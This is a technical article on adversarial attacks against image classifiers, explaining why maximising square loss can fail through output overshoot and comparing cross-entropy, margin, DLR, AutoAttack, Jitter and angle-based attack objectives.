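Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) note in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the linear approximation is exact for networks of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, as long as the perturbation switches no unit on or off.

The loss is the same for δ and −δ because squaring removes the sign, but the label depends on the sign. To the same approximation, δ changes the true class's lead over class $j$, measured by $f^\top(v_y-v_j)$, by $(v_y-v_j)^\top J\delta$. If δ reduces this lead, −δ increases it by the same amount. Curvature in the network makes the two losses differ slightly, but this difference doesn't indicate which sign leads to a wrong label.

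An attack that maximises $\|J\delta\|^2$ in a Euclidean ball looks for the top singular direction of $J$, which is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive. Roth and colleagues show that projected gradient ascent finds this direction in much the same way as the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by $J^\top$. Each round enlarges the most sensitive component relative to the others. Their attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, which for a perfectly fitted input is the square root of the square loss.

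In the more common maximum-norm ball, finding the exact maximum of $\|J\delta\|$ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Reducing the lead over one chosen class is easy because, under the linear approximation, the best perturbation moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of one gradient. Maximising square loss is therefore the harder problem, and its solution may not cause a misclassification.

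A network with three classes and two input coordinates shows both ways this can go wrong. The codes are those for cat, dog and fox in the plane, and the network has a third output that no code uses. At a perfectly fitted picture of a cat, let

$$f(x+\delta)=(1+3\delta_1,\;0,\;c\,\delta_2),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le 0.5 .$$

If $c=1$, the output is most sensitive to $\delta_1$, and the attack ends at $\delta_1=0.5$ or $\delta_1=-0.5$. The outputs are (2.5, 0, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0), and both have a loss of 2.25. For the first output, the classifier still predicts cat, with a confidence of 2. For the second, cat has a confidence of 0, and dog and fox share the rest equally.

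If $c=4$, the most sensitive coordinate is $\delta_2$. The attack ends at (1, 0, 2) or (1, 0, −2), where the loss is 4 and the classifier predicts cat with confidence 1. The misclassified input at $\delta_1=-0.5$ is still in the ball, but the attack does not select it because its loss is only 2.25. Changing the sign of δ does not help.

### What a random start changes

Other methods that look for the largest change in a network's output have the same zero gradient at the clean input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduces TRADES, a training method that searches for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the clean output. This objective is at its minimum at the clean input, so the method adds a little Gaussian noise before the first gradient step. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) instead uses a second-order approximation and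 the power method, starting from a random direction. This works unless the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to the most sensitive one, and one iteration of the power method was enough for good results. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the same second-order argument to perturb radio signals.

The attacker must still choose the sign of the direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, point out that the most sensitive direction always comes as a pair, $v$ and $-v$. They compute the change in the network's predicted probabilities for both and keep the direction with the larger change, which is sensible when the aim is to change the output as much as possible. Someone attacking a square-loss classifier should instead check the predicted label at both perturbed inputs.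 In the example with $c=1$, this finds the misclassified input immediately, whereas comparing losses gives a tie.

With random starts, the sign depends on chance. With $c=1$, half the starts lead to each end, so an attacker who uses ten starts and checks the label after every run misses the misclassified input about once in a thousand attempts. With $c=4$, almost every run ends in the harmless direction. Some runs may pass through misclassified inputs on the way, so it helps to check the label after every step too.

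For an input that already overshoots its target, random starts help much less than the earlier two-coordinate example suggests. In that example, 45% of starts fell on the useful side of the target when the margin was 1.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives them all weights of equal size and the attacker can again move the margin by up to 1.5. A start drawn uniformly from the ball changes the margin by a sum of 3,072 small random terms. Most of these cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $1.5/\sqrt{3\cdot3072}$, or about 0.016. A margin of 1.1 is more than six standard deviations above the target, so practically every run starts on the wrong side and raises the margin further.

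*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) observes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, because these explore more of the input space. Here the restarts are very different images, but the classifier's outputs for them are nearly the same. At a margin of 1.001, by contrast, about 47% of starts would be below the target.

The gradient at a random start $\delta_0$ shows what decides between the two cases. For any number of classes it is approximately

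$$2J^\top\big(f(x)-v_y+J\delta_0\big).$$

If the original error $f(x)-v_y$ is much smaller than the random change $J\delta_0$, chance determines the attack's direction. If the error is much larger, every run starts in nearly the same direction, and all of them fail if that direction is overshoot. The second case is likely to be more common in robustness tests, because they normally use test images, which the network fits less closely than its training images.

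A network that resists PGD but falls to a stronger attack may have a problem other than overshoot. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) kept training small networks with squared error on 1,000 MNIST digits long after the networks had fitted the data. With the Adam optimiser, the networks suddenly appeared robust to PGD late in training, but their accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack+, a set of stronger attacks. When the researchers kept the squared error but switched to a more stable variant of Adam, the apparent robustness did not develop. They blame unstable training, which also left many of the networks' units inactive. Square loss alone cannot explain that result, and identifying overshoot in a real network requires checking where the attacked outputs end up.

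## Why attacks on cross-entropy mostly avoid the fault

When an output overshoots its target, square loss rises but cross-entropy falls. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's leads, the amounts $z_y-z_j$ by which its logit exceeds each of the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_y}$ gives

$$-\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-(z_y-z_j)}\Big).$$

Each exponential shrinks as its lead grows. To raise cross-entropy, an attack therefore has to reduce at least one lead.

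### Where each gradient points

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p-e_y$, the softmax probabilities minus the one-hot label. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is always negative and every other entry is positive. An uphill step in the logits therefore lowers the true-class logit and raises all the others, whatever the current output. The gradient of one-hot square loss is $2(z-e_y)$, so the sign of each entry depends on whether that output is above or below its target.

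Suppose a classifier given a picture of a cat outputs (1.4, −0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. The cross-entropy gradient is (−0.32, 0.14, 0.18), so an attack that follows it lowers the cat output and raises the other two. The square-loss gradient is (0.8, −0.4, 0.2), so an attack that follows it raises the cat output further and lowers the dog output.

An attacker changes the input and not the logits, so the logits can't usually move independently. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

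$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\nabla_x(z_j-z_y).$$

The gradient of cross-entropy has one term for each wrong class. Each term points in a direction that reduces the correct class's lead over that wrong class, and its weight is the wrong class's probability. With two classes there is only one term, so the step always heads for the boundary. With more classes, the step is a compromise between these directions. The weights give cross-entropy two weaknesses. They can spread the attack over too many classes, and they can all be almost zero, which makes the gradient tiny.

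The table compares the losses for ten classes with one-hot codes.

| Output: true class, one rival, other eight | Label | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | right | 0 | 1.46 |
| 2, 0, 0 | right | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4, 0, 0 | right | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | tie | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | 2 | 2.46 |

In each of the first three rows, the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer and cross-entropy falls. Adding 0.5 to all ten outputs raises the square loss of a perfect output to 2.5 but doesn't change cross-entropy.

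These outputs could come from a network trained with square loss. An attacker can still compute cross-entropy on them, because the predicted class is the one with the largest output under either loss. For simplex codes, the inner products $f^\top v_k$ can serve as logits. (The recovered probabilities are less convenient, because a negative one has no logarithm.)

### Two thresholds

If the label is right, no lead is negative, so each exponential is at most 1 and cross-entropy is at most $\log K$. If the label is wrong, at least one lead is negative, so its exponential exceeds 1 and cross-entropy is above $\log 2$. A cross-entropy above $\log K$, which means the true class has probability below $1/K$, therefore guarantees a wrong label. A cross-entropy below $\log 2$, which means that probability is above $1/2$, guarantees a right one. With ten classes, the two thresholds are about 2.30 and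 0.69.

A predicted label is always right when cross-entropy is below a lower threshold and always wrong when it is above an upper one. With two classes these thresholds coincide, so maximising cross-entropy is reliable. Square loss has only the lower threshold (0.5 for one-hot codes), because outputs can overshoot their targets and produce any loss while the label is still right.

The upper threshold also gives a sufficient condition for the attack to succeed with more than two classes. If some input in the ball gives a wrong class a lead of more than $\log(K-1)$ over the true class, the cross-entropy at that input exceeds $\log K$, so the input that maximises cross-entropy must be misclassified. For ten classes the required lead is 2.2 logits. If no wrong class leads by that much anywhere in the ball, the maximiser may still be classified correctly.

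### A correct label with the higher loss

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes a correctly classified output that has a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. With ten classes, the correctly classified output gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so its cross-entropy is 2.21. The misclassified output gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, so its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the correctly classified output.

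This doesn't show that both outputs can occur in one perturbation ball, but a second example from the same paper does. A linear classifier with three classes and two input coordinates has the logits

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(-x_2,\;-x_1,\;x_1).$$

The input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. After a perturbation $(\eta_1,\eta_2)$, the logits are $(1-\eta_2,-\eta_1,\eta_1)$. Increasing $\eta_2$ lowers the true class's logit, while changing $\eta_1$ raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's.

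Cross-entropy is highest where $(e^{\eta_1}+e^{-\eta_1})\,e^{\eta_2-1}$ is highest. This expression increases with $\eta_2$, so its maximum lies on the upper edge of the ball, where $\eta_2=\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}$. Along that edge, the logarithm of the expression has slope $\tanh\eta_1-\eta_1/\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}$. For positive $\eta_1$ this is negative, because $\tanh\eta_1$ is less than $\eta_1$ and the square root is less than 1. By symmetry, the maximum is at $\eta_1=0$. The attack therefore uses its whole budget to lower the true class's output, but that class still wins by 0.2 to 0.

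An attacker who maximises the lead of the third class over the first maximises $\eta_1+\eta_2$ instead. This produces the diagonal perturbation (0.57, 0.57), which makes the classifier choose a wrong label.

| Objective | Perturbation | Logits | Label | Cross-entropy | Square loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | right | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Lead of third class | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | wrong | 0.92 | 0.96 |
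| One-hot square loss | (0.8, 0) | (1, −0.8, 0.8) | right | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Maximising square loss also fails here, in a different way. The original output is exactly the one-hot target (1, 0, 0), and the two rival logits change twice as fast as the true class's logit would, measured in squared distance. The attack therefore moves only the rival logits, and neither overtakes the true class's.

The cross-entropy failure depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits changes no predicted label, but it moves the maximum of the cross-entropy to about (0.48, 0.64), where the classifier predicts the third class. In general, multiplying the logits by $c$ reduces the lead that guarantees success from $\log(K-1)$ to $\log(K-1)/c$. With a large enough $c$, cross-entropy depends almost entirely on the smallest lead.

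Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which appeared online in 2025, to this work. The work's wider argument is that a trainer should minimise an upper bound on classification error, such as cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises such a bound may cause no errors.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in image classifiers and called the failures "high-loss non-adversarial examples". For one CIFAR-10 image, PGD on cross-entropy reached a loss of 1.196 but failed, with the true class at 30% and its nearest rival at 20%. Another attack succeeded with a loss of only 1.057, with the true class at 35% and a rival at 57%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images that an attack on the margin broke, and its failed images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. Across the paper's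 comparisons, 1.5% to 3% of images showed the problem.

Those figures compare the end points of imperfect searches, so they don't prove that the highest cross-entropy in each ball belongs to a correctly classified image. The margin attack also wasn't better overall. On a ResNet-34, the images that the margin attack broke and PGD missed made up 1.57% of the dataset, while those that PGD broke and the margin attack missed made up 1.84%.

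Cross-entropy can also rise without any new errors when one perturbation has to change many labels. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and the usual objective is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. Since cross-entropy has no upper limit, pixels that are already wrong can dominate the average. *TsallisPGD* (2026) replaces cross-entropy with a bounded variant that lets the attacker concentrate the gradient on pixels at a chosen level of confidence.

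### When the gradient rounds to zero

When the network is very confident, all the weights $p_j$ in the input gradient are tiny. Suppose the true class leads its only serious rival by 20 logits. The rival's probability is then about $2\times10^{-9}$, and in 32-bit arithmetic the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The term $p_y-1$, which should lower the true class's logit, becomes zero. With a lead of more than about 100 logits, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and the whole gradient is zero.

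PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so small values are harmless as long as they are accurate, but an entry of exactly zero produces no step. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) makes this point for targeted attacks, in which the attacker minimises cross-entropy for a target class $t$. If the network is confident in the true class $y$, the logit gradient starts close to $e_y-e_t$, where its magnitude is greatest. It fades only as the target's probability approaches 1, after the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on the same network starts where the gradient is close to zero.

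A defence can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish without improving the classifier, because multiplying all logits by a large constant can shrink the gradient to zero but leaves every decision unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. Defensive distillation, an early defence, also enlarged the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank them again, made two other small changes, and got the network to assign their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST digits. The Max-Mahalanobis center defence uses squared distances to widely spaced class centres as logits, and these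 can be similarly extreme.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the scale automatically. Before each step, they divide the logits by the current gap Δ between the top two and multiply by a constant $t$, treating Δ as fixed when they differentiate. An earlier version of the method used $t=1$, while the new one uses the $t$ that maximises the weight on the leading pair. For two classes, this weight is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which is largest at $t\approx1.28$.

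One network, trained by a method called neural level sets, classified 81.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and appeared to keep 79.1% accuracy under PGD with plain cross-entropy. Rescaling the logits with $t=1$ reduced that to 40.2%, and an attack on the margin reduced it to 40.1%. The plain and rescaled attacks both used cross-entropy, so the scale of the logits explains nearly all of the gap between the plain attack and the margin attack.

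On most other CIFAR-10 networks, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by one to three percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to smaller rounding errors, but the counterexample of Robey and colleagues suggests another explanation. Near the decision boundary Δ is small, so dividing by it enlarges the logits, which makes cross-entropy behave like the margin. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The improved choice of $t$ typically made a difference of less than 0.1 points.

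*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the network's last features and the weight vector of the class. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes the softmax probability can't exceed 0.45 unless the attacker multiplies the cosines by a constant. The cosine ignores the lengths of the weight vectors and any bias terms, so if these differ between classes, the class with the largest cosine may not be the predicted one.

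### Objectives built from score differences

Attackers can avoid the softmax by using differences between logits. In the table, $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the sorted logits, and overshoot means that the true class's lead over every other class grows.

| Objective to maximise | Formula | Can overshoot raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner margin | $\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y$ | no |
| One chosen wrong class $t$ | $z_t-z_y$ | no |
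| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | $(\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y)/(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})$ | sometimes |

The Carlini–Wagner margin is the negative of the ordinary margin, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Maximising it exactly over the ball therefore finds a misclassified input whenever the ball contains one. The margin also works for square-loss networks, where the scores are the output coordinates or the output's inner products with the codes.

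*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* chose this objective after comparing seven candidates in a targeted form. The attack minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times the objective. For the softmax-based candidates, the gradient was about $2^{-20}$ around a typical original image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, and made the attack greedy. The logit margin changes almost linearly during the search, so one constant works throughout, and the attack using this margin succeeded on every image tested.

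Consistency doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will reach the maximum. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example with three classes. One wrong class's score rises as the input moves right and the other's rises as it moves left, but only the second can overtake the true class. The margin depends only on whichever wrong class scores higher, so an attack that starts in the right half of the interval moves to the right end, where the classifier is still correct. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

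Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack on $z_t-z_y$ for each wrong class. In a linear model each of these objectives is linear, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum, and one run per wrong class always finds a misclassified input if there is one. In a million random three-class linear problems, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.2% of the vulnerable inputs. MultiTargeted also succeeds on the counterexample of Robey and colleagues, where targeting either wrong class yields a successful diagonal perturbation.

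For deep networks, Gowal and colleagues have no such guarantee, and they construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any network, if an adversarial example exists, the best result over all wrong classes is adversarial, but this assumes exact maximisation. Their version, BETA, used 30 steps per class and no restarts. It came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine strong CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times faster.

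The margin still changes with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein designed DLR, which divides the margin by another logit difference to remove that dependence. DLR is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and positive for a misclassified one, so maximising it exactly is as reliable as maximising the margin exactly.

Doubling all the logits leaves DLR unchanged, but overshoot can still raise it. If the true class leads its two closest rivals by 1 and 1.2, DLR is −1/1.2, or −0.83. If the leads grow to 2 and 4, DLR rises to −0.5, even though the classifier is now more confident. An attack can therefore raise DLR without approaching the boundary. But DLR can't exceed zero while the label is right, so overshoot can't score higher than a successful attack, whereas with square loss it can.

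At a perfect one-hot output, all the wrong classes tie, so DLR is at its minimum of −1. Lowering the true class's score slightly doesn't change it. DLR can increase only if one wrong class scores higher than all the others.

### How AutoAttack combines them

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail:

- PGD with an automatic step size (APGD) on cross-entropy.
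- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The targeted DLR divides $z_t-z_y$ by $z_{(1)}-(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$, so it needs at least four classes. None of the four attacks uses square loss, even if the network was trained with it. Square Attack is named after the shape of its perturbations, not the loss.

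APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the objective, or when the best value has stopped improving. After each reduction, it resumes from the point with the highest objective so far. Resuming there is sensible with cross-entropy or DLR, but with square loss it would return the search to the input with the most overshoot.

Croce and Hein compared the objectives on 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. In the full evaluation of more than 50 classifiers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure for all but two, and more than 10 points below it for 13.

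*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard, but argues for testing at many values of ε, since a single value can make a failed attack look like robustness. The mix of attacks also matters. Yu and colleagues could not use PGD to reduce the accuracy of a network trained with MMA below 47% on any objective they tried, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8%.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin was the most reliable single objective on average, though cross-entropy sometimes beat it. Switching between two objectives during a run worked better than using either alone. On average, combining cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by a further 1.39 points.

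The 2026 method of Liu and colleagues maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. Overshoot always lowers this difference, and the difference is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. But its gradient passes through the softmax. In the older comparison of seven objectives, a targeted version found adversarial examples for only 44% to 74% of MNIST images with randomly chosen targets. Liu and colleagues also report that optimising the difference directly tends to get stuck, so they first minimise the true class's probability, then suppress the other classes one rank at a time so that the strongest wrong class gains probability.

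This attack succeeded on 58.8% of CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255, compared with 57.3% for APGD and 56.6% for PGD. At ε = 16/255 and above, APGD succeeded slightly more often.

### Square loss after a softmax

A softmax before the square loss makes overshoot impossible. The true class's probability can't exceed its target of 1, and no other probability can fall below its target of 0. The loss is

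$$L=(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2 .$$

The derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ if $i=k$ and $-p_ip_k$ otherwise. Applying the chain rule and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=-2\,p_y L,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=2\,p_j\Big(p_y+p_j-\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

The gradient of the square loss always pushes the true class's logit down. While the classifier's prediction is correct, $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at most $p_y$, so the gradient pushes every wrong class's logit up. The signs are therefore the same as for cross-entropy until the attack succeeds.

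When the classifier is confident and correct, the square-loss gradient is much smaller than the cross-entropy gradient. Let $u=1-p_y$ be the total probability of the wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient for the true logit has size $u$. Since $L$ is at most $2u^2$, the square-loss gradient has size at most $4u^2$. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.01 and the square-loss gradient is 0.0004, a factor of 25. At a confidence of 0.9999, the factor is 2,500. In finite precision, the square-loss gradient becomes exactly zero at about half the logit lead at which the cross-entropy gradient does.

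If the wrong classes share $u$ equally, the ratio between the two gradients is $\frac{2K}{K-1}\,p_y(1-p_y)$. Apart from the 2, this is the factor that *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* identifies as the cause of slow training. It slows training at the start, when $p_y$ is near 1/K, and hinders attacks when $p_y$ is near 1.

Even when outputs are bounded, a correctly classified output can have a higher square loss than a misclassified one. The loss can be as high as $1-1/K$ when the label is right and as low as 0.5 when it is wrong. In the ten-class example of Robey and colleagues, the correctly classified output has a loss of 0.88 and the misclassified one 0.52, so an attack that maximises square loss again chooses the correctly classified output. In their linear example, however, the highest square loss is 0.594, at a misclassified input, while the input that maximises cross-entropy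 has a square loss of 0.578. Square loss increases when an attack concentrates probability on one rival class, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of objective in an attack called Jitter. The attack divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by a constant α, applies softmax and maximises the Euclidean distance to the one-hot label. This scaling keeps the logits between −α and α, so the gradient doesn't vanish however confident the original network was. Jitter also adds random noise to the output at each step so that it tries different wrong classes.

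Each part's contribution is clearest on a network whose logits were unusually close to zero. APGD on cross-entropy left it with 52.3% accuracy, and rescaling the logits cut this to 18.3%. Replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance lowered accuracy by only another 0.2 points, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.5%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the original failure to how little the loss changed between steps. Another explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient weights all wrong classes almost equally when logits are near zero, because each has a probability of about 1/K. The attack therefore lowers the true class's logit relative to the average wrong class instead of the closest one.

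Jitter was a stronger attack than APGD on cross-entropy, the margin or DLR for all 19 networks compared, but for 17 of them it beat the best of the three by less than 1.4 points.

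## Simplex-coded image classifiers: the angle attack and its rivals

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether square loss makes real image classifiers more robust, so they needed attacks that would still work despite overshoot. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with either cross-entropy or square loss on simplex codes, and counted how many test images each network still classified correctly under attack. They trained on ordinary images, except in a smaller comparison that used adversarial training.

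They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 and a Wide ResNet (WRN-16-10, with fewer layers but many more channels in each) for both datasets. They trained every combination of dataset, architecture and loss five times, for a total of 40 networks, and reported averages. Apart from the loss, they kept the default settings and chose only between two pairs of learning rate and batch size. With the higher learning rate, both ResNets trained with square loss did no better than chance, at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10 with simplex codes but no more than 89.8% with one-hot codes.

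### Attacking the direction of the output

Doubling an output changes its length but not its direction, and the predicted class depends only on the direction. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced square loss with the cosine of the angle between the output and the correct code:

$$\cos(f,v_y)=\frac{f^\top v_y}{\|f\|}.$$

The paper calls this the angle attack. The attack has to lower the cosine between the output and the correct code, which widens the angle between them. The paper says that it maximises the cosine, but that would turn the output towards the correct code.

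The gradient of the cosine with respect to the output is $\big(v_y-\cos(f,v_y)\,f/\|f\|\big)/\|f\|$. This vector is perpendicular to $f$, so a small step along it turns the output without making it longer. An attacker gains nothing from overshoot, because the cosine is 1 at every positive multiple of $v_y$.

A low enough cosine guarantees a wrong label, at least for outputs in the span of the codes. Write $s_k=f^\top v_k$ for the inner products. Any output in the span equals $\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k s_kv_k$, and since the codes add up to zero, subtracting $s_y$ from every coefficient changes nothing:

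$$f=\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k\neq y}(s_y-s_k)(-v_k).$$

If the label is right, no coefficient in this sum is negative. Let $A$ be the total of the coefficients, including the factor in front. Each vector $-v_k$ has inner product $1/(K-1)$ with $v_y$, so $f^\top v_y=A/(K-1)$. Each also has length 1, so the length of $f$ is at most $A$. The cosine of the angle between $f$ and $v_y$ is therefore at least $1/(K-1)$ for a correctly classified output, and any output with a lower cosine is misclassified.

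With ten classes, this threshold is 0.11. The label must be right if the cosine exceeds an upper threshold of $\sqrt{(K-2)/(2(K-1))}$, the cosine at the midpoint between two codes. For ten classes, this is 0.67. Between 0.11 and 0.67, the label can be right or wrong.

With three classes, the two thresholds coincide at 0.5, so the angle attack is fully reliable if the optimiser is perfect. The three-class linear classifier of Robey and colleagues is a good test because maximising cross-entropy fails on it. Subtracting the average from its three logits doesn't change any predicted label and lets us treat them as inner products with simplex codes. The lowest cosine in the ball is 0.40, at the perturbation (0.48, 0.64). The original logits there are (0.36, −0.48, 0.48), so the classifier wrongly chooses the third class.

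With ten classes, the angle attack can fail in much the same way as cross-entropy. Suppose one reachable output gives the true class a probability of 0.204, four rivals 0.199 each and the rest zero. Its label is right and its cosine is 0.35. Another reachable output gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so its label is wrong, but its cosine is 0.65. A perfect angle attack would choose the first output because its cosine is lower, even though only the second is misclassified.

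With two classes and one output, the cosine is the sign of the margin. It is flat everywhere except at the boundary, so a gradient attack can't use it.

### Where the angle attack starts, and where it can get lost

The gradient of the cosine is zero whenever $f$ is a positive multiple of $v_y$, including at a perfectly fitted input, where $f=v_y$. The angle attack therefore needs a random start, just as an attack on square loss does.

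A random start moves the output slightly sideways, and the attack then increases that movement. Within the span of the codes, this always helps the attack to some extent. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v_y$, its inner products with the other codes sum to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and that rival class gains on the true class.

However, the cosine falls equally in opposite sideways directions, so an attacker who looks only at the cosine can't tell which is better, even when one reaches the boundary much sooner. With ten classes, an output that moves sideways from $v_y$ towards a rival's code reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.12, where the cosine is 0.67. In the opposite direction, the scores of the other eight rivals rise at the same slow rate, and the output has to move 8.94 to reach the boundary, where the cosine is 0.11. These are the same two thresholds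 as before.

The guarantee also fails if the network has an extra output dimension that affects neither the label nor the recovered probabilities. At $f=v_y+h$, with $h$ in that dimension, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\|h\|^2}$. When $\|h\|=10$, the cosine is below 0.10, which is under the threshold for ten classes, but the label is still correct. With this extra dimension, only a negative cosine guarantees a wrong label. An attacker can restore the original threshold by removing $h$ from the output before computing the cosine.

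It is unclear whether this problem affected the experiments. Hu and colleagues' training objective sums over K outputs, which leaves one spare dimension, but the code coordinates they list need only K−1.

### Cross-entropy on the recovered probabilities

Hu and colleagues also tried two objectives built from the recovered probabilities $\hat p_k=\big((K-1)f^\top v_k+1\big)/K$:

$$L_1=-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat p)_y,\qquad L_2=-\log \hat p_y .$$

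$L_1$ applies softmax to the recovered probabilities as if they were logits, which works even if some are negative. This is the same as using cross-entropy with logits $\frac{K-1}{K} f^\top v_k$.

With ten classes and a perfect output $v_y$, $L_1=\log(1+9e^{-1})\approx1.46$. Overshooting to $2v_y$ doubles the true class's lead in $\hat p$ from 1 to 2 and lowers $L_1$ to $\log(1+9e^{-2})\approx0.80$. An attack that maximises $L_1$ therefore moves the output in the opposite direction.

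$L_2$ also falls with overshoot, from 0 to −0.64. It is undefined when $\hat p_y$ is zero or negative, but the predicted label is already wrong by then. The recovered probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K. If $\hat p_y$ is below 1/K, another class must have a higher probability.

The table compares the four objectives for ten classes. The attacker tries to raise each of them except the cosine.

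| Output | Label | Square loss | Cosine | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_y$ | right | 0 | 1 | 1.46 | 0 |
| $2v_y$ | right | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.64 |
| $v_y+h$, with $\|h\|=2$ | right | 4 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0 |
| midpoint of $v_y$ and $v_j$ | tie | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.92 | 0.69 |
| $v_j$ | wrong | 2.22 | −0.11 | 2.46 | infinite |

In the third row, the output has moved in the unused dimension. Both square loss and the angle attack rank it above the midpoint, but neither $L_1$ nor $L_2$ changes.

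$L_1$ was the strongest of these objectives in most of the tests with 100-step PGD. The only exception Hu and colleagues report is the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2/255, where the angle attack did better. They also write that the angle attack significantly outperformed plain square loss, but they don't give the size of the improvement, which would show how much overshoot mattered in practice.

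$L_1$ might beat the angle attack because its gradient is nonzero at a perfectly fitted input, where the cosine's gradient is zero. Softmax gives each of the nine other classes the same weight there, about 0.085, so the gradient of $L_1$ simplifies to $-0.85\,\nabla\hat p_y$ and the first step directly lowers the true class's score. $L_2$ has the same first step, since its gradient is $-\nabla\hat p_y/\hat p_y$ and PGD in the maximum norm uses only the signs.

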